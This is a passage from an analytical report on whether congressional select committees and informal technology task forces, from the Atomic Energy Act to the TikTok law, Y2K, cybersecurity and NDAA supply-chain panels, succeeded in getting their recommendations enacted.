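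Events followed a similar order in 2002 but moved faster. President George W. Bush proposed a Department of Homeland Security on June 6, after a Senate committee had already marked up a bill to create one. On June 19 the House created a select committee of nine party leaders, and twelve other committees had until July 12 to send it their recommendations. The select committee ignored many of the recommendations, kept close to the White House plan, and approved the bill 5 to 4 along party lines. The House passed it on July 26, 37 days after creating the committee. The Senate did not finish until after the November election.

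The House also created a homeland security committee for the following Congress, with 50 members and a budget of almost $11 million but no particular bill to pass. In two years the Speaker sent it six bills and a resolution. It had the lead on two of the bills, one of which passed the House 415 to 0 but did not pass the Senate, while the other reached the House calendar but never passed the House. Three of the remaining bills led to laws, two of them through Senate bills on the same subjects, but other committees had the lead on all three. The Congressional Research Service thought the panel seemed to be at a disadvantage against the standing committees, even though it had much the same powers.

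### Panels that could only recommend

On June 20, 1950, the House created a seven-member committee, chaired by New York Democrat James Delaney, to investigate chemicals in food. The committee could issue subpoenas and recommend legislation, but it could not report bills. In October 1951 the House expanded the investigation to include cosmetics. The committee's main proposal in 1952 was to require companies to show that a chemical was safe before using it. Under existing law, the government generally had to prove that a chemical already on the market was harmful.

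Three later laws put much of that into effect. A. L. Miller, a Nebraska physician who had served on the committee, sponsored the 1954 law that required limits on pesticide residues in crops. The 1958 law required companies to establish the safety of new food additives before selling them. Delaney got a provision into that law forbidding the government to approve any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. The 1960 law applied a similar rule to coloring. The committee influenced these laws mainly through Miller and Delaney, who kept working on the subject after the committee closed. The committee of jurisdiction handled the 1958 bill, as it would have without Delaney's panel.

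Delaney's committee made a similar recommendation about cosmetics, which mostly failed. Companies still do not need government approval before they sell a new cosmetic ingredient, except for coloring. Congress did not thoroughly revise the cosmetics law until 2022, and even then it required companies only to keep evidence of safety, not to get permission. The same members investigated food and cosmetics with the same powers, so the panel's lack of authority to report bills cannot explain why its recommendation on food did so much better.

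The House created the committee on export controls in September 1961 to examine the Export Control Act of 1949, which the government used to limit trade with communist countries. The committee reported on May 31, 1962, a month before the act was due to expire. Congress renewed the act on July 1 and directed the President to refuse exports that would add significantly to a hostile country's economic strength, as well as those that would add to its military strength. Congress would have had to deal with the act that summer anyway, so at most the committee deserves credit for the new restriction.

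The House voted 336 to 0 in 1963 to create a committee on government research, to find out how much the government was spending on science and whether agencies were duplicating each other's work. The committee could recommend legislation but not report it. It published its studies and closed in January 1965, and no statute seems to have resulted. The vote to create the committee had not committed members to any particular change in the law.

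The Cox committee, chaired by Christopher Cox of California, began work in June 1998 after reports that American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. Its classified report of January 1999 made 38 recommendations, and the public version came out in May. In June, Cox and the senior Democrat, Norman Dicks, offered an amendment to the NDAA that contained many of the recommendations, and the House adopted it without a dissenting vote. The final law, signed in October, had a title on proliferation and export controls. Most of the provisions it took from the committee required agencies to monitor satellite launches, consult each other on licenses or send Congress reports, and some of these duties were to conduct studies.

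The 2000 NDAA also created the National Nuclear Security Administration to run the nuclear weapons program inside the Energy Department. The Cox committee had asked whether the department should keep that program at all, but a June 1999 report from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board probably influenced the change more directly. In October 1998, while the committee was still investigating, the same alarm over China that had led Congress to create the committee also led it to move control of satellite exports back to the State Department.

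The Cox committee, which could not report bills, has a record that looks better than that of the 2003 homeland security committee, which could report them and which Cox also chaired. A good part of the Cox committee's recommendations became law within 16 months, while none of the bills on which the homeland security committee had the lead became law in two years. The earlier committee had the advantages of a unanimous report, a worried Congress and a yearly defense bill that could include its recommendations.

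The committee on energy independence and global warming ran from 2007 to 2011 under Edward Markey of Massachusetts. It held 80 hearings and briefings, and its supporters credit it with contributing to the energy law of December 2007 and the clean energy spending in the 2009 stimulus. It is hard to tell how much it contributed, because the standing committees were working on energy at the same time. Its largest project was a bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions. Markey wrote it with Henry Waxman, who by then chaired the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Markey also led a subcommittee. The House passed the bill in June 2009 by 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it.

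### The TikTok law

The House created its select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party in January 2023, by 365 votes to 65. *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 118th Congress* (Hudiburg, 2023) describes the committee as working "in an investigatory capacity". Fifteen months later, a bill introduced by its chair and its senior Democrat became law, and it could remove TikTok from American phones.

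In December 2022, before they had a committee, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, sponsored a bill to ban TikTok, whose parent company, ByteDance, is Chinese. They feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect data on Americans or influence what Americans saw. The bill failed, as did other attempts in 2023, including one that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved on a party-line vote and a bipartisan Senate bill that would have given the Commerce Department broad powers over foreign technology.

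Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi tried again on March 5, 2024, with a narrower bill that the Justice Department had helped draft. The bill would give ByteDance about six months to sell TikTok. If ByteDance did not sell, app stores and web hosting companies would face large fines for distributing or supporting the app in the United States.

The House referred the bill to the Energy and Commerce Committee, the standing committee with jurisdiction over communications. Its chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, supported the bill and had questioned TikTok's chief executive in a long hearing the year before. At least two of its members, Neal Dunn and Kathy Castor, also sat on the select committee. On March 7 TikTok sent its users a message urging them to call Congress, and members' offices received many calls. The committee approved the bill that day by 50 to 0. On March 13 the House passed it by 352 to 65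 under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority.

The Senate was less keen. The bill went to the Commerce Committee, whose chair, Maria Cantwell, did not commit to it and held no markup. In April, Speaker Mike Johnson got around this by putting a revised version in an aid package for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan that the Senate badly wanted to pass. Cantwell supported the new version, which gave ByteDance nine months, with a possible three more. The House passed the part of the package containing it on April 20 by 360 to 58. The Senate passed the whole package on April 23 by 79 to 18, and President Biden signed it the next day, 50 days after Gallagher introduced his bill.

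The select committee provided sponsors from both parties, a year of hearings on China, and a draft of the bill. Energy and Commerce formally approved it, and the Speaker attached it to a larger bill. Letting the select committee report the bill itself might have saved a couple of days in March. The main obstacle was the Senate, where a House committee's power to report bills has no effect.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then repeatedly ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it while he looked for a buyer. Control of the American business passed to a new joint venture only in January 2026. So the law imposed a duty on private companies, but they could ignore it for a year.

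The TikTok bill was only one of the committee's many proposals. In December 2023 the committee had published almost 150 recommendations on economic competition with China. Two more measures it had supported became law in December 2025, when the NDAA restricted federal business with certain Chinese biotechnology companies and American investment in some Chinese technology. Like the TikTok bill, both passed as part of larger bills.

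### Whether the power to report makes the difference

On a strict count, the committees that could report bills did much better. Laws resulted from the work of all five that received a particular bill or plan, counting the two space committees as one. Of the six without authority to report bills, only the food and China competition committees have an important statute that can be clearly traced to their members. If this authority made no difference, a gap at least this wide would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time.

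A more generous count makes the gap disappear. The export control, Cox and global warming committees each have some claim to a law, and the 2003 homeland security committee belongs in the group with authority to report bills, though it is an awkward case. Each group then has five successes out of six. The result depends almost completely on how much credit a panel should get for a law that another committee reported, and there is no agreed rule for that.

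Authority to report bills did not lead to stricter laws either. The Atomic Energy Act and the 1978 energy laws put heavy duties on private companies, but so did the food laws and the TikTok law. The Space Act and the Homeland Security Act mainly reorganized the government.

The stronger objection to the strict count is that the House and Senate seem to give a select committee this power when they have more or less decided to legislate. In every one of the five successful cases, somebody with influence had a bill or a plan by the time the committee existed, or was about to produce one:

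- In 1945 a War Department bill was already in the House.
- In 1958 the President approved a plan for a space agency on the day the House created its committee.
- In 1975 the chair introduced the offshore oil bill on the day he got the committee to handle it.
- In 1977 the committee's whole subject was a message that Carter had delivered the day before.
- In 2002 members of both parties regarded a homeland security department as "a foregone conclusion", in the words of the Congressional Research Service.

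The leaders also chose members who would produce a bill. John Rhodes, the House Republican leader in 1977, said he would appoint Republicans "who will want legislation, and not those who do not want it". He was talking about a Democratic president's plan, which Republicans mostly ended up opposing.

An older committee, unrelated to technology, shows the order of events even more clearly. In August 1954 the House created a select committee to study benefits for the families of dead servicemen and prepare legislation, but the committee could not report a bill. The House renewed it in February 1955 and added that power, according to the U.S. Government Publishing Office. It did so because the members had finished their study and were ready to write a bill. A law followed in August 1956.

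Reporting authority is probably more a sign that a law is coming than a cause of one. The homeland security committee of 2003 fits this explanation because it had the authority but no bill that had to pass, and it achieved little. The TikTok law also fits, because its sponsors and the Speaker were determined to pass it and did so without that authority.

The power to report bills can still be useful. When a dozen committees share a subject, a select committee with a deadline is a decent way for a House leader to get a single text. Leaders can also do this through the Rules Committee, as the Congressional Research Service points out. The House passed the 2002 homeland security bill in 37 days, and it seems unlikely that twelve committees would have agreed on a text that quickly by themselves. But a House committee's help ends when the bill leaves the House. About four-fifths of the time the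 energy plan took to become law came after the House passed it, as did more than three-quarters of the time for the homeland security bill.

Twelve cases spread over almost 80 years cannot separate these effects. The Congress of 1946 had different rules and parties and far fewer staff than the Congress of 2024, and Congress did not assign authority at random. The table also omits select committees that leaders proposed but the House never created, and technology bills that standing committees passed without a temporary panel. The cases do show that panels without authority have sometimes produced strict and lasting law, as the food committee did, and that authority has not guaranteed any law.

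The 2007 talks over the House's new global warming committee come closest to testing whether the power to report bills matters, because the committee was denied that power for reasons other than a lack of will to legislate. Speaker Nancy Pelosi badly wanted a climate bill, and she and other members considered letting the committee report one. John Dingell, who chaired Energy and Commerce and had the main claim to the subject, stood to lose by this and objected. They compromised on a committee that could only advise. If the missing power had been what mattered, the climate bill should have failed in the House. Instead, it passed there in 2009, after Waxman had replaced Dingell as chair, and failed in the Senate, where more power for Markey's committee would not have helped.

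## Case histories of informal technology task forces

The eight panels described here worked between 1998 and 2022, and none could report a bill. Four drew members from several committees: a House task force and a Senate special committee on the year 2000 computer problem, a House Republican group on cybersecurity, and a working group on encryption. The other four each belonged to one standing committee. House Financial Services had one task force on financial technology and another on AI, and House Armed Services had one on the future of defense and one on supply chains. The Senate special committee was a formal committee but did much the same work as its House counterpart.

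### The year 2000 problem

Many computers of the 1990s stored only the last two digits of the year and could not tell 2000 from 1900. Two House subcommittees had been holding hearings on the problem since 1996, one on federal management, chaired by Steve Horn of California, and one on technology, chaired by Constance Morella of Maryland. In June 1998 Speaker Gingrich put Horn and Morella in charge of a House Y2K Task Force to oversee repairs in government and industry. Horn said its main objective was "to inspire action", according to Nextgov's *House forms Y2K task force to work with Senate* (1998). At a March 1999 hearing, transcribed in Federal News Service's *Y2K Computer Litigation* (1999), Morella described the task force as simply the two subcommittees, so it may have been little more than a new name for work already under way.

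The Year 2000 task force came fairly close to producing a law of its own. On October 13, 1998, the House passed Morella's Year 2000 Preparedness Act, which combined several earlier bills. The Senate received it the next day but never voted on it (Nunno 1999, *Year 2000 Problem*).

Horn had more success with funding. In June 1998 he told the White House budget office to expect at least $4 billion in emergency funds and said that Gingrich was determined to provide it, according to Route Fifty's *Horn* (1998). The House then removed the money from two spending bills because some members wanted matching cuts elsewhere, but the omnibus spending law of October 1998 restored $3.35 billion. This funding counts as permissive because it paid agencies to fix their computers without adding a duty to do so.

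The Senate created its Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem on April 2, 1998, under Robert Bennett, a Utah Republican, and Christopher Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, to study the problem and recommend legislation. The committee's *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem* explains that because the committee could not report bills, the Senate's leaders chose members from committees that could, such as Judiciary and Armed Services. The two senior members of the Appropriations Committee also served *ex officio*.

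The special committee held 35 hearings and made legislative recommendations twice. Both times Congress passed a law.

The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of 1998 limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their Year 2000 computer problems, which many had been afraid to discuss for fear of lawsuits. The White House announced a draft on July 14, and Bennett introduced it on July 30 "by request", the Senate's label for a bill introduced on someone else's behalf. The Judiciary Committee approved it in September, and President Clinton signed it on October 19, 81 days after its introduction. The special committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, 2000), counts this as one of its two recommendations. But Clinton (1998), in *Statement on Senate Action on Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure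 Legislation*, said that the bill built on his administration's proposal. The dates support him, and the committee's main contribution was to supply the sponsors.

U.S. Congress' *Y2K Act* (1999) went much further. It covered lawsuits over date failures that happened before 2003, except those for personal injury. It capped the punitive damages that a small business could owe at $250,000 or three times the actual damages, whichever was less. In most cases other than contract disputes, each defendant had to pay only for its own share of the harm. The act overrode conflicting state laws. It also stopped lenders from foreclosing on a home because a date failure had blocked a mortgage payment.

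The House Judiciary Committee reported the House bill on May 7, 1999, and the Senate Commerce Committee handled the Senate version. Clinton signed the act on July 20, less than five months after its introduction in the House. The special committee says Dodd played an important part in passing it. The House task force has a weaker claim to credit. Horn and Morella held what Morella called the first House hearing on year 2000 lawsuits, nine weeks before the House passed the bill.

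Both laws bind private parties, the strongest grade, but mainly by limiting what people could win in court. Apart from the foreclosure rule, they protected companies and imposed few new duties on them. An earlier bill of Bennett's would have required every publicly traded company to disclose its year 2000 risks. It never passed, but it prompted the Securities and Exchange Commission to issue guidance and later an enforceable release that created a duty to disclose those risks. The disclosure bill that did pass made disclosure safer for companies.

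Congress had also begun to legislate before either panel existed. The NDAA for fiscal year 1997, which became law in 1996, required the Defense Department to assess its risks and buy equipment that could handle the date change. The fiscal year 1999 act barred the department from spending money to develop or modernize systems that could not handle it. Those duties bound an agency, and the committees that write the NDAA could have imposed them without help from a task force.

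The year 2000 problem also had a deadline that no one could extend. Companies, the White House and senior members of both parties all wanted legislation passed before it, which is rare for a new technology.

### The cybersecurity task force of 2011

House Republican leaders formed the House Republican Cybersecurity Task Force on June 24, 2011, and asked Mac Thornberry of Texas to lead it. At least nine House committees had a claim on cybersecurity, and nine of the group's twelve members represented those committees. House leaders took a similar approach with their bipartisan AI task force in 2024. Thornberry (2011), in *Statement Of Rep. Mac Thornberry*, told a House subcommittee that the 2011 group aimed to give the committees a framework for legislation and had got past many turf problems by putting everyone in one room.

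The task force reported in early October, after a little over three months. It recommended voluntary incentives instead of broad regulation, wanted companies and the government to share information about attacks, and was skeptical of large, comprehensive bills. It left the drafting to others, reasoning that "the current standing committees are in the best position to write the legislation".

In 2012 the House passed four cybersecurity bills, all narrower than the single comprehensive bill the Senate preferred. At least one did not originate with the task force. The Science Committee had already approved the Cybersecurity Enhancement Act when the task force published its report, which mentions the bill in an appendix. The Senate took up none of the four, and its own bill failed two votes to end debate. President Obama then issued an executive order covering some of the same ground. The House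 passed its four bills again in the next Congress, with some amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Laws Relating to Cybersecurity* (2014).

The obstacles were partly substantive. Business groups disliked the security standards in the Senate bill, and the White House had threatened to veto the House's information-sharing bill because of its weak privacy protections.

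On December 18, 2014, at the end of that Congress, Obama signed five bills with cybersecurity provisions. Four had started in the Senate. Exactly a year later, he signed the Cybersecurity Act of 2015. The table compares the task force's main requests with these laws.

| Task force's request, October 2011 | What Congress had enacted by the end of 2015 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Protect companies from lawsuits when they share information about threats | Cybersecurity Act of 2015 | Permissive for companies, binding on anyone who might sue them |
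| Have agencies monitor their systems continuously instead of filling in checklists, and write the Homeland Security Department's role into law | Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 | Binding on agencies |
| Develop voluntary security standards with industry | Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 | Permissive |
| Give the Homeland Security Department more freedom in hiring and pay | Section of a 2014 law on Border Patrol pay | Permissive |
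| Set up a clearinghouse outside government for sharing threat information | Not enacted; the 2015 act made the Homeland Security Department the main channel | – |
| Simplify the state laws on telling customers about stolen data | Not enacted | – |
| Add computer fraud to the racketeering law | Not enacted | – |

The information-sharing law took the longest. The House Intelligence and Homeland Security Committees each reported a bill, and the House passed both in the same week of April 2015 and combined them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity and Information Sharing*. The Senate passed its own bill in October. By then the government had disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of more than 20 million people from its personnel office, which made inaction harder to defend. Congressional leaders attached the final text to the year-end spending law, about four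 and a half years after the task force began.

Almost everything in these laws either binds agencies or permits actions without requiring them. Congressional Research Service analysts noted that several provisions authorized activities already under way, such as the government's center for monitoring cyber threats. The strongest provision, in the 2014 security act, lets the Homeland Security Department issue directives that other civilian agencies must obey. The 2015 act allows companies to share information but does not require it. Its information-sharing title expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress revived it that November with a short extension.

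It is unclear how much of this legislation came from the task force. The White House had sent Congress its own proposals in May 2011, a month before the task force was formed, and the task force said that parts of them matched its recommendations. Members of Congress had also introduced more than 300 cybersecurity bills since 2009, so Congress had other sources of ideas. Six laws from more than 300 bills is a rate of less than 2 percent, about the same as for bills in general.

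A better argument for the task force is that its members, having agreed on a framework, went on to lead committees that could use it. By January 2015 four of the twelve chaired House committees: Thornberry (Armed Services), Michael McCaul (Homeland Security), Bob Goodlatte (Judiciary) and Jason Chaffetz (Oversight). McCaul's committee reported one of the two information-sharing bills. Three and a half years was a long wait for a first law, but it gave members time to reach these positions. It's hard to say whether they would have backed the same bills without the task force.

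### The encryption working group of 2016

In February 2016 a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get data off an encrypted iPhone from its investigation of a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Apple resisted, and the FBI eventually found another way in. That March the chairs and senior Democrats of the House Energy and Commerce and Judiciary committees set up a joint working group on government access to encrypted data, made up of those four leaders plus two Republicans and two Democrats from each committee.

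The Encryption Working Group published its report on December 20, 2016, after six months of meetings with police, intelligence agencies, companies and academics. Ten of its twelve members signed the report, and the two who did not were from the Energy and Commerce Committee.

The report made four observations: weakening encryption "works against the national interest", foreign companies could supply encryption if American ones could not, no single solution would suit every agency, and Congress should encourage police and technology companies to cooperate. Its suggestions for the next Congress were mostly questions, such as how police might legally hack into devices and whether the Constitution lets the government make people unlock their phones. The most concrete suggestion was that Congress formally authorize a Justice Department center that helps police with communications technology.

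No statute can be traced to the group. The nearest candidate is the CLOUD Act of March 2018, which let American investigators demand data that American companies store abroad. The working group had noted that existing law might be inadequate for this. But a case about Microsoft's servers in Ireland, then before the Supreme Court, is a much better explanation for the act, and congressional leaders added it to a large spending law. The data-sharing agreements it allows with foreign governments may not require companies to be able to decrypt data, so the act did not address the main question.

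It would be a little unfair to call this a plain failure, because the group's firmest advice was that Congress should not weaken encryption, and Congress did not. Senators had already drafted a bill to make companies decrypt data on demand, but it did not become law. A count of enacted recommendations leaves out advice against passing a law, even when Congress follows it. The count also can't show whether the advice had any effect, because Congress does not act on most issues and might have left encryption alone anyway.

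The committees had the jurisdiction they needed, and their chairs signed the report. But they had no proposal that both the police and the technology companies could accept.

### Financial Services: financial technology and AI

Maxine Waters, the California Democrat who chaired the Financial Services Committee, announced two task forces in May 2019. Stephen Lynch of Massachusetts led the one on financial technology, and Bill Foster of Illinois led the one on AI. They were to examine how new technology was changing lending, payments and other financial services, and what regulators should do about it. Both began holding hearings in June 2019, were renewed in the new Congress of 2021, and continued until the end of 2022.

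Neither group produced one consolidated list of recommendations like the cybersecurity task force's, so the best evidence is the bills their chairs introduced. Foster's Improving Digital Identity Act would have set up a government-wide effort to give people a secure way to prove who they are online. Lynch's ECASH Act would have had the Treasury develop an electronic form of cash. Neither bill had become law when the task forces closed. Foster's bill also shows a difficulty with putting a technology panel inside one committee. The bill dealt largely with how government agencies operate, so it fell mainly to the House Oversight Committee instead of his own.

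No later statute seems to contain a proposal that clearly came from either group. Lynch's task force held hearings on digital currency, and the GENIUS Act of July 2025 imposed duties on companies that issue stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value. But the act was a Senate bill, and the Senate Banking Committee reported it more than two years after the task force closed. In 2023 the Financial Services Committee, by then under a Republican chair, had replaced the task force with a regular subcommittee on digital assets and financial technology, which is more likely to have influenced the act.

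The committee got a major law through Congress while its task forces were at work. In 2019 it approved anti-money-laundering bills, including one requiring many companies to report their real owners to the government. Congress put a version of them into the NDAA for fiscal year 2021, which became law in January 2021 over President Trump's veto. The law also required the Treasury to study how financial technology affects efforts to stop financial crime. That requirement is closer to the task forces' subject than anything else in the law, but it is the weakest kind of provision.

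### Armed Services: the future of defense and supply chains

The Armed Services Committee writes the House version of the NDAA, and Congress has passed an NDAA every year since 1961. In October 2019 the committee's chair, Adam Smith, and its senior Republican, Mac Thornberry, created the Future of Defense Task Force. Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, led the task force, which was to work out what the military would need to stay ahead of China and Russia in technology.

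The report, released on September 29, 2020, called for a national effort on AI modeled on the Manhattan Project. It also recommended that the Pentagon consider at least one AI or autonomous alternative before funding any major weapons program, and that it spend at least 3.4 percent of its budget on science and technology.

By then the committee had finished its main work on that year's NDAA, which the House had passed in July. The group's proposals could still have been added in the final negotiations with the Senate or the following year. Neither the weapons rule nor the 3.4 percent floor appears to have become law. In the NDAA for fiscal year 2022, Congress did tell the Pentagon to review where it could use AI and to set performance goals. That provision was in keeping with the report, but also with the work of the National Security Commission on AI, an advisory commission that had been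 giving Congress draft statutory text. Any influence the task force had on the provision can't be separated from the commission's.

In March 2021 Smith and Mike Rogers of Alabama, who had succeeded Thornberry, created a second group, the Defense Critical Supply Chain Task Force. Its leaders were Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, and Mike Gallagher, who later chaired the House's China committee. The pandemic had caused shortages of goods ranging from masks to computer chips, and the group's job was to find out which military supplies depended on countries that might cut them off.

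The task force reported on July 22, 2021, about six weeks before the committee's markup, with legislative proposals meant for that year's NDAA. It wanted the Pentagon to track the risks in its supply chains and reduce its reliance on China and other adversaries. President Biden signed the NDAA on December 27, 2021, nine months after the task force began. The law required the Defense Department to draw up and carry out a plan to reduce that reliance. The provision binds an agency, although the department had a lot of freedom in deciding what the plan should contain.

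The White House had ordered its own review of supply chains in February 2021, so the task force was working on a problem the administration already wanted to address. Still, the law closely matches the proposal, and the group's members sat on the committee that wrote the bill.

### Jurisdiction or a yearly bill

The table puts the eight panels side by side. Years run from a panel's creation to the law.

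| Panel | Committee or vehicle that carried its proposals | Law | Years | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House Y2K Task Force, 1998 | Year-end spending law | Emergency funds, with shared credit | 0.3 | Permissive |
| Senate Y2K special committee, 1998 | Judiciary and Commerce committees; separate bills | Disclosure law of 1998; Y2K Act of 1999 | 0.5 and 1.3 | Binding on private parties |
| Cybersecurity task force, 2011 | Several committees; separate bills, then a spending law | Parts of five laws in 2014 and one in 2015 | 3.5 and 4.5 | Mostly binding on agencies, or permissive |
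| Encryption working group, 2016 | None | None | – | – |
| Financial technology and AI task forces, 2019 | None | None known | – | – |
| Future of Defense Task Force, 2019 | Possibly the NDAA | No provision clearly its own | – | – |
| Supply chain task force, 2021 | Armed Services Committee; NDAA | Part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2022 | 0.8 | Binding on agencies |

Being part of the committee of jurisdiction did little by itself to help a group produce law. The two Financial Services groups were part of theirs, and neither is known to have produced a law. The encryption group is an even clearer example, because its members included the leaders of both relevant committees. The cybersecurity task force was outside the committees and needed half a dozen of them to act, yet Congress enacted several of its ideas.

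The yearly defense bill, the NDAA, looks like the larger advantage, judging mainly by the supply chain task force. A stand-alone bill on the Pentagon's suppliers would have needed floor time in both chambers, but as part of the NDAA it only had to stay in through the negotiations. The cybersecurity group's most important proposal also became law inside a bill that Congress had to pass, after the House twice failed to get an earlier version through the Senate.

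But a yearly bill helps a panel only if the panel reports in time. The two Armed Services groups had the same parent committee, chair and bill, though one reported in time for the markup and the other reported after the House had voted. The timing could easily explain much of the difference between them. So could their requests, since a plan to rely less on China is easier to ask for than a fixed share of the defense budget.

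Other committees can use the NDAA too, as Financial Services did with its money laundering bills, so its task forces could have tried the same route. Lack of access to the NDAA therefore can't fully explain the task forces' poor record. The money laundering bills also had an advantage over Foster's and Lynch's because the House had already passed them and senators had similar text of their own.

The Y2K laws are the main exception. Both passed as separate bills within months because everyone who mattered wanted a law before the same date. Agreement of that kind can get a bill passed without a larger bill to carry it. The encryption group's experience shows that jurisdiction is not enough when that agreement is missing.

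Using the NDAA also has a drawback. Most of the bill consists of instructions to the Defense Department, so a task force that relies on it will tend to get duties for an agency rather than for companies. The only laws in the table that mainly bind private parties went through the judiciary and commerce committees as standalone bills. The NDAA may therefore be less useful to a panel that wants to regulate technology companies, even though it is the quickest route to a statute. It can impose duties on companies, as the money laundering law shows, but that law relied on text that both chambers had worked on for years.

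### Missing cases and uncertain credit

The claim for the yearly defense bill rests largely on one provision from one task force, so a single additional case could change the conclusion. The Armed Services Committee might well have written that provision anyway after the shortages of 2020. If so, the Armed Services task forces have no better record than the Financial Services ones.

These panels are also not a random sample. Oleszek used press reports to list nine task forces and working groups that House Republican leaders set up in 1997 and 1998. Two of them, the Y2K Task Force and a High Technology Working Group, dealt mainly with technology. He also counted ten Democratic task forces in 1999. Nobody seems to have traced what became of most of their proposals, so the real failure rate for informal task forces is probably higher than in the table.

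Credit gets harder to assign as time passes. In 2011 the cybersecurity task force suggested that Congress look into requiring companies to report serious attacks. In March 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to do so, but by then the Cyberspace Solarium Commission had recommended a similar law and a ransomware attack had shut down the country's largest fuel pipeline. Counting the law as a success would raise the task force's score and credit it with imposing a duty on private companies. Probably few people who worked on the law would give the task force that credit.

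Comparing texts can also understate a task force's influence. McCaul and Goodlatte took what they had learned on the task force into committees they later chaired, which such a comparison would not show. Interviews with the members and staff who drafted the laws might reveal it, but the interviewees would be judging their own influence.

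## Why recommendations fail to become law

Four of the eight informal technology panels produced no law that clearly contains their proposals. Members of Congress and political scientists give six main explanations for failures like these. Each explanation implies that some panels should do better than others, so the cases can provide evidence for or against it.

### Committees guard their jurisdiction

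Committee members get their influence from their committee's jurisdiction, so the chair has a reason to ignore outsiders' proposals on subjects it covers. If this explains most failures, recommendations from panels drawn from the committee of jurisdiction should become law more often than those from outside panels. The committees should also be willing to write their own bills on the subjects the panels studied.

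Committee chairs have objected to task forces. Oleszek dates the modern prominence of task forces to Speaker O'Neill, who used them partly to draft legislation. By April 1991, four committee chairmen had complained publicly and called a meeting of every chairman whose committee could report bills. Ways and Means Chairman Dan Rostenkowski said, "This task force disease has become contagious."

In the same Congress, House Democrats adopted a party rule that gave the committee of jurisdiction at least five legislative days (roughly, days when the House meets) to consider and report on any bill from a task force that their leaders had appointed. Five days is very little time, and the rule did not let the committee stop the bill.

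The political scientist David King gives a reason to doubt that committees would ignore a new technology. In *The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (1994), he studied 2,534 hearings that the House Commerce Committee held from 1947 to 1990. He found that committees gain jurisdiction mainly when they are referred bills that no committee clearly owns. House rules protect established claims so well that committees compete mostly over new subjects, or old ones that events have changed. Some employ aides, known as "border cops", to defend their territory and look for more. In his 1997 book *Turf Wars*, King attributes the competition partly to members' wish for an electoral advantage.

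Adler and Wilkerson (2008), in *Intended Consequences*, dispute King's account of where jurisdictions come from and give more credit to reforms that the whole House adopts. But if King is right about new subjects, rivalry should make committees hurry to hold hearings and introduce bills on a new technology. Rivalry might delay a law or change who gets credit for it, but it would not keep committees from taking up the subject.

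The technology cases mostly count against the jurisdiction explanation too. The encryption group worked inside the committees of jurisdiction and produced no known law, while the 2011 cybersecurity task force worked outside them and got several ideas enacted. Members also have routine ways to settle jurisdictional disputes. *Resolving House Committee Jurisdictional Disputes* (Oleszek, 2007) explains that an internet bill that amends telecommunications law will go to Energy and Commerce, while one that amends antitrust law will go to Judiciary. Chairs also waive their claims by letter, on the understanding that this sets no precedent.

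The explanation works much better for recommendations to change the committees themselves. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission proposed a select committee on cybersecurity in each chamber, but neither chamber has created one. King (2003, *Statement by Professor David C. King*) told a House panel that it was "virtually impossible" to get a majority to agree to significant changes in their own committees' powers.

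#### The Gingrich task forces

The task forces that Speaker Gingrich used in 1995 and 1996 are the hardest case for the jurisdiction explanation. They had the Speaker's support but no formal authority, and several prevailed even when committee chairs objected. *In with the GOP* (Davidson 1996) cites a count of 35 task forces in the House in late 1995. The best known wrote the Republican Medicare plan over the objections of the chairmen of Ways and Means and Commerce, the two committees involved. When the Agriculture Committee would not approve the House leaders' farm bill, the leaders had the Budget Committee write one.

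The House passed both measures as part of a large budget bill, which President Clinton vetoed in December 1995. The Medicare plan failed, but the Agriculture Committee then approved a similar farm bill, which became law in April 1996. So overriding the committees got the proposals through the House quickly but did not get them enacted.

The immigration task force did better. Gingrich expected "very bold reform" to pass the House by September 1995, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). The group's chairman, Elton Gallegly of California, says it made more than 80 recommendations and most became law the following year (*Illegal Immigration*), but he is judging his own work and gives no list. The bill went through the Judiciary Committee, and the House was still debating it in March 1996 (Congressional Record, 1996). That September, Republicans dropped a provision named after Gallegly that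 would have let states deny public schooling to illegal immigrants. Clinton had threatened a veto over it, according to the immigration lawyer Austin Fragomen.

A Speaker can therefore overcome a committee's resistance in the House. But most technology task forces don't have a Speaker determined to pass their bills, so committee chairs may obstruct them more easily. Even Gingrich's leadership team relied less on task forces after the first year. An aide told a reporter in 1996 that the leaders now knew "better how to use the committees".

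According to the Congressional Institute, Speaker Paul Ryan tried to avoid conflict with committees in 2016 by filling six task forces with committee chairs. The next year, when Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, Congress passed a tax law, but the Senate rejected the Republican health care bills. The chairs already supported both efforts, so the different outcomes must have another cause.

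### No larger bill to carry the proposal

If recommendations fail because there is no bill to carry them, panels whose subject has a yearly bill should do better, provided they report in time for it. The Armed Services supply chain task force fits this prediction. So does the Solarium Commission, whose staff gave the NDAA much of the credit for getting its recommendations into law.

*Recipe for Success* (2025), published by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), the think tank that houses the commission's successor project, is based on interviews with commissioners and staff. The commission's executive director, Mark Montgomery, had been policy director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. Three of the four members of Congress on the commission, Representatives Mike Gallagher and Jim Langevin and Senator Angus King, sat on the Armed Services committees, and Langevin chaired a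 subcommittee. The commission published its report in March 2020, as the pandemic was disrupting lobbying. Montgomery said that people looking for material for the NDAA found the commission's proposals among the easiest to use. FDD counts 22 of them in the act that became law the following January.

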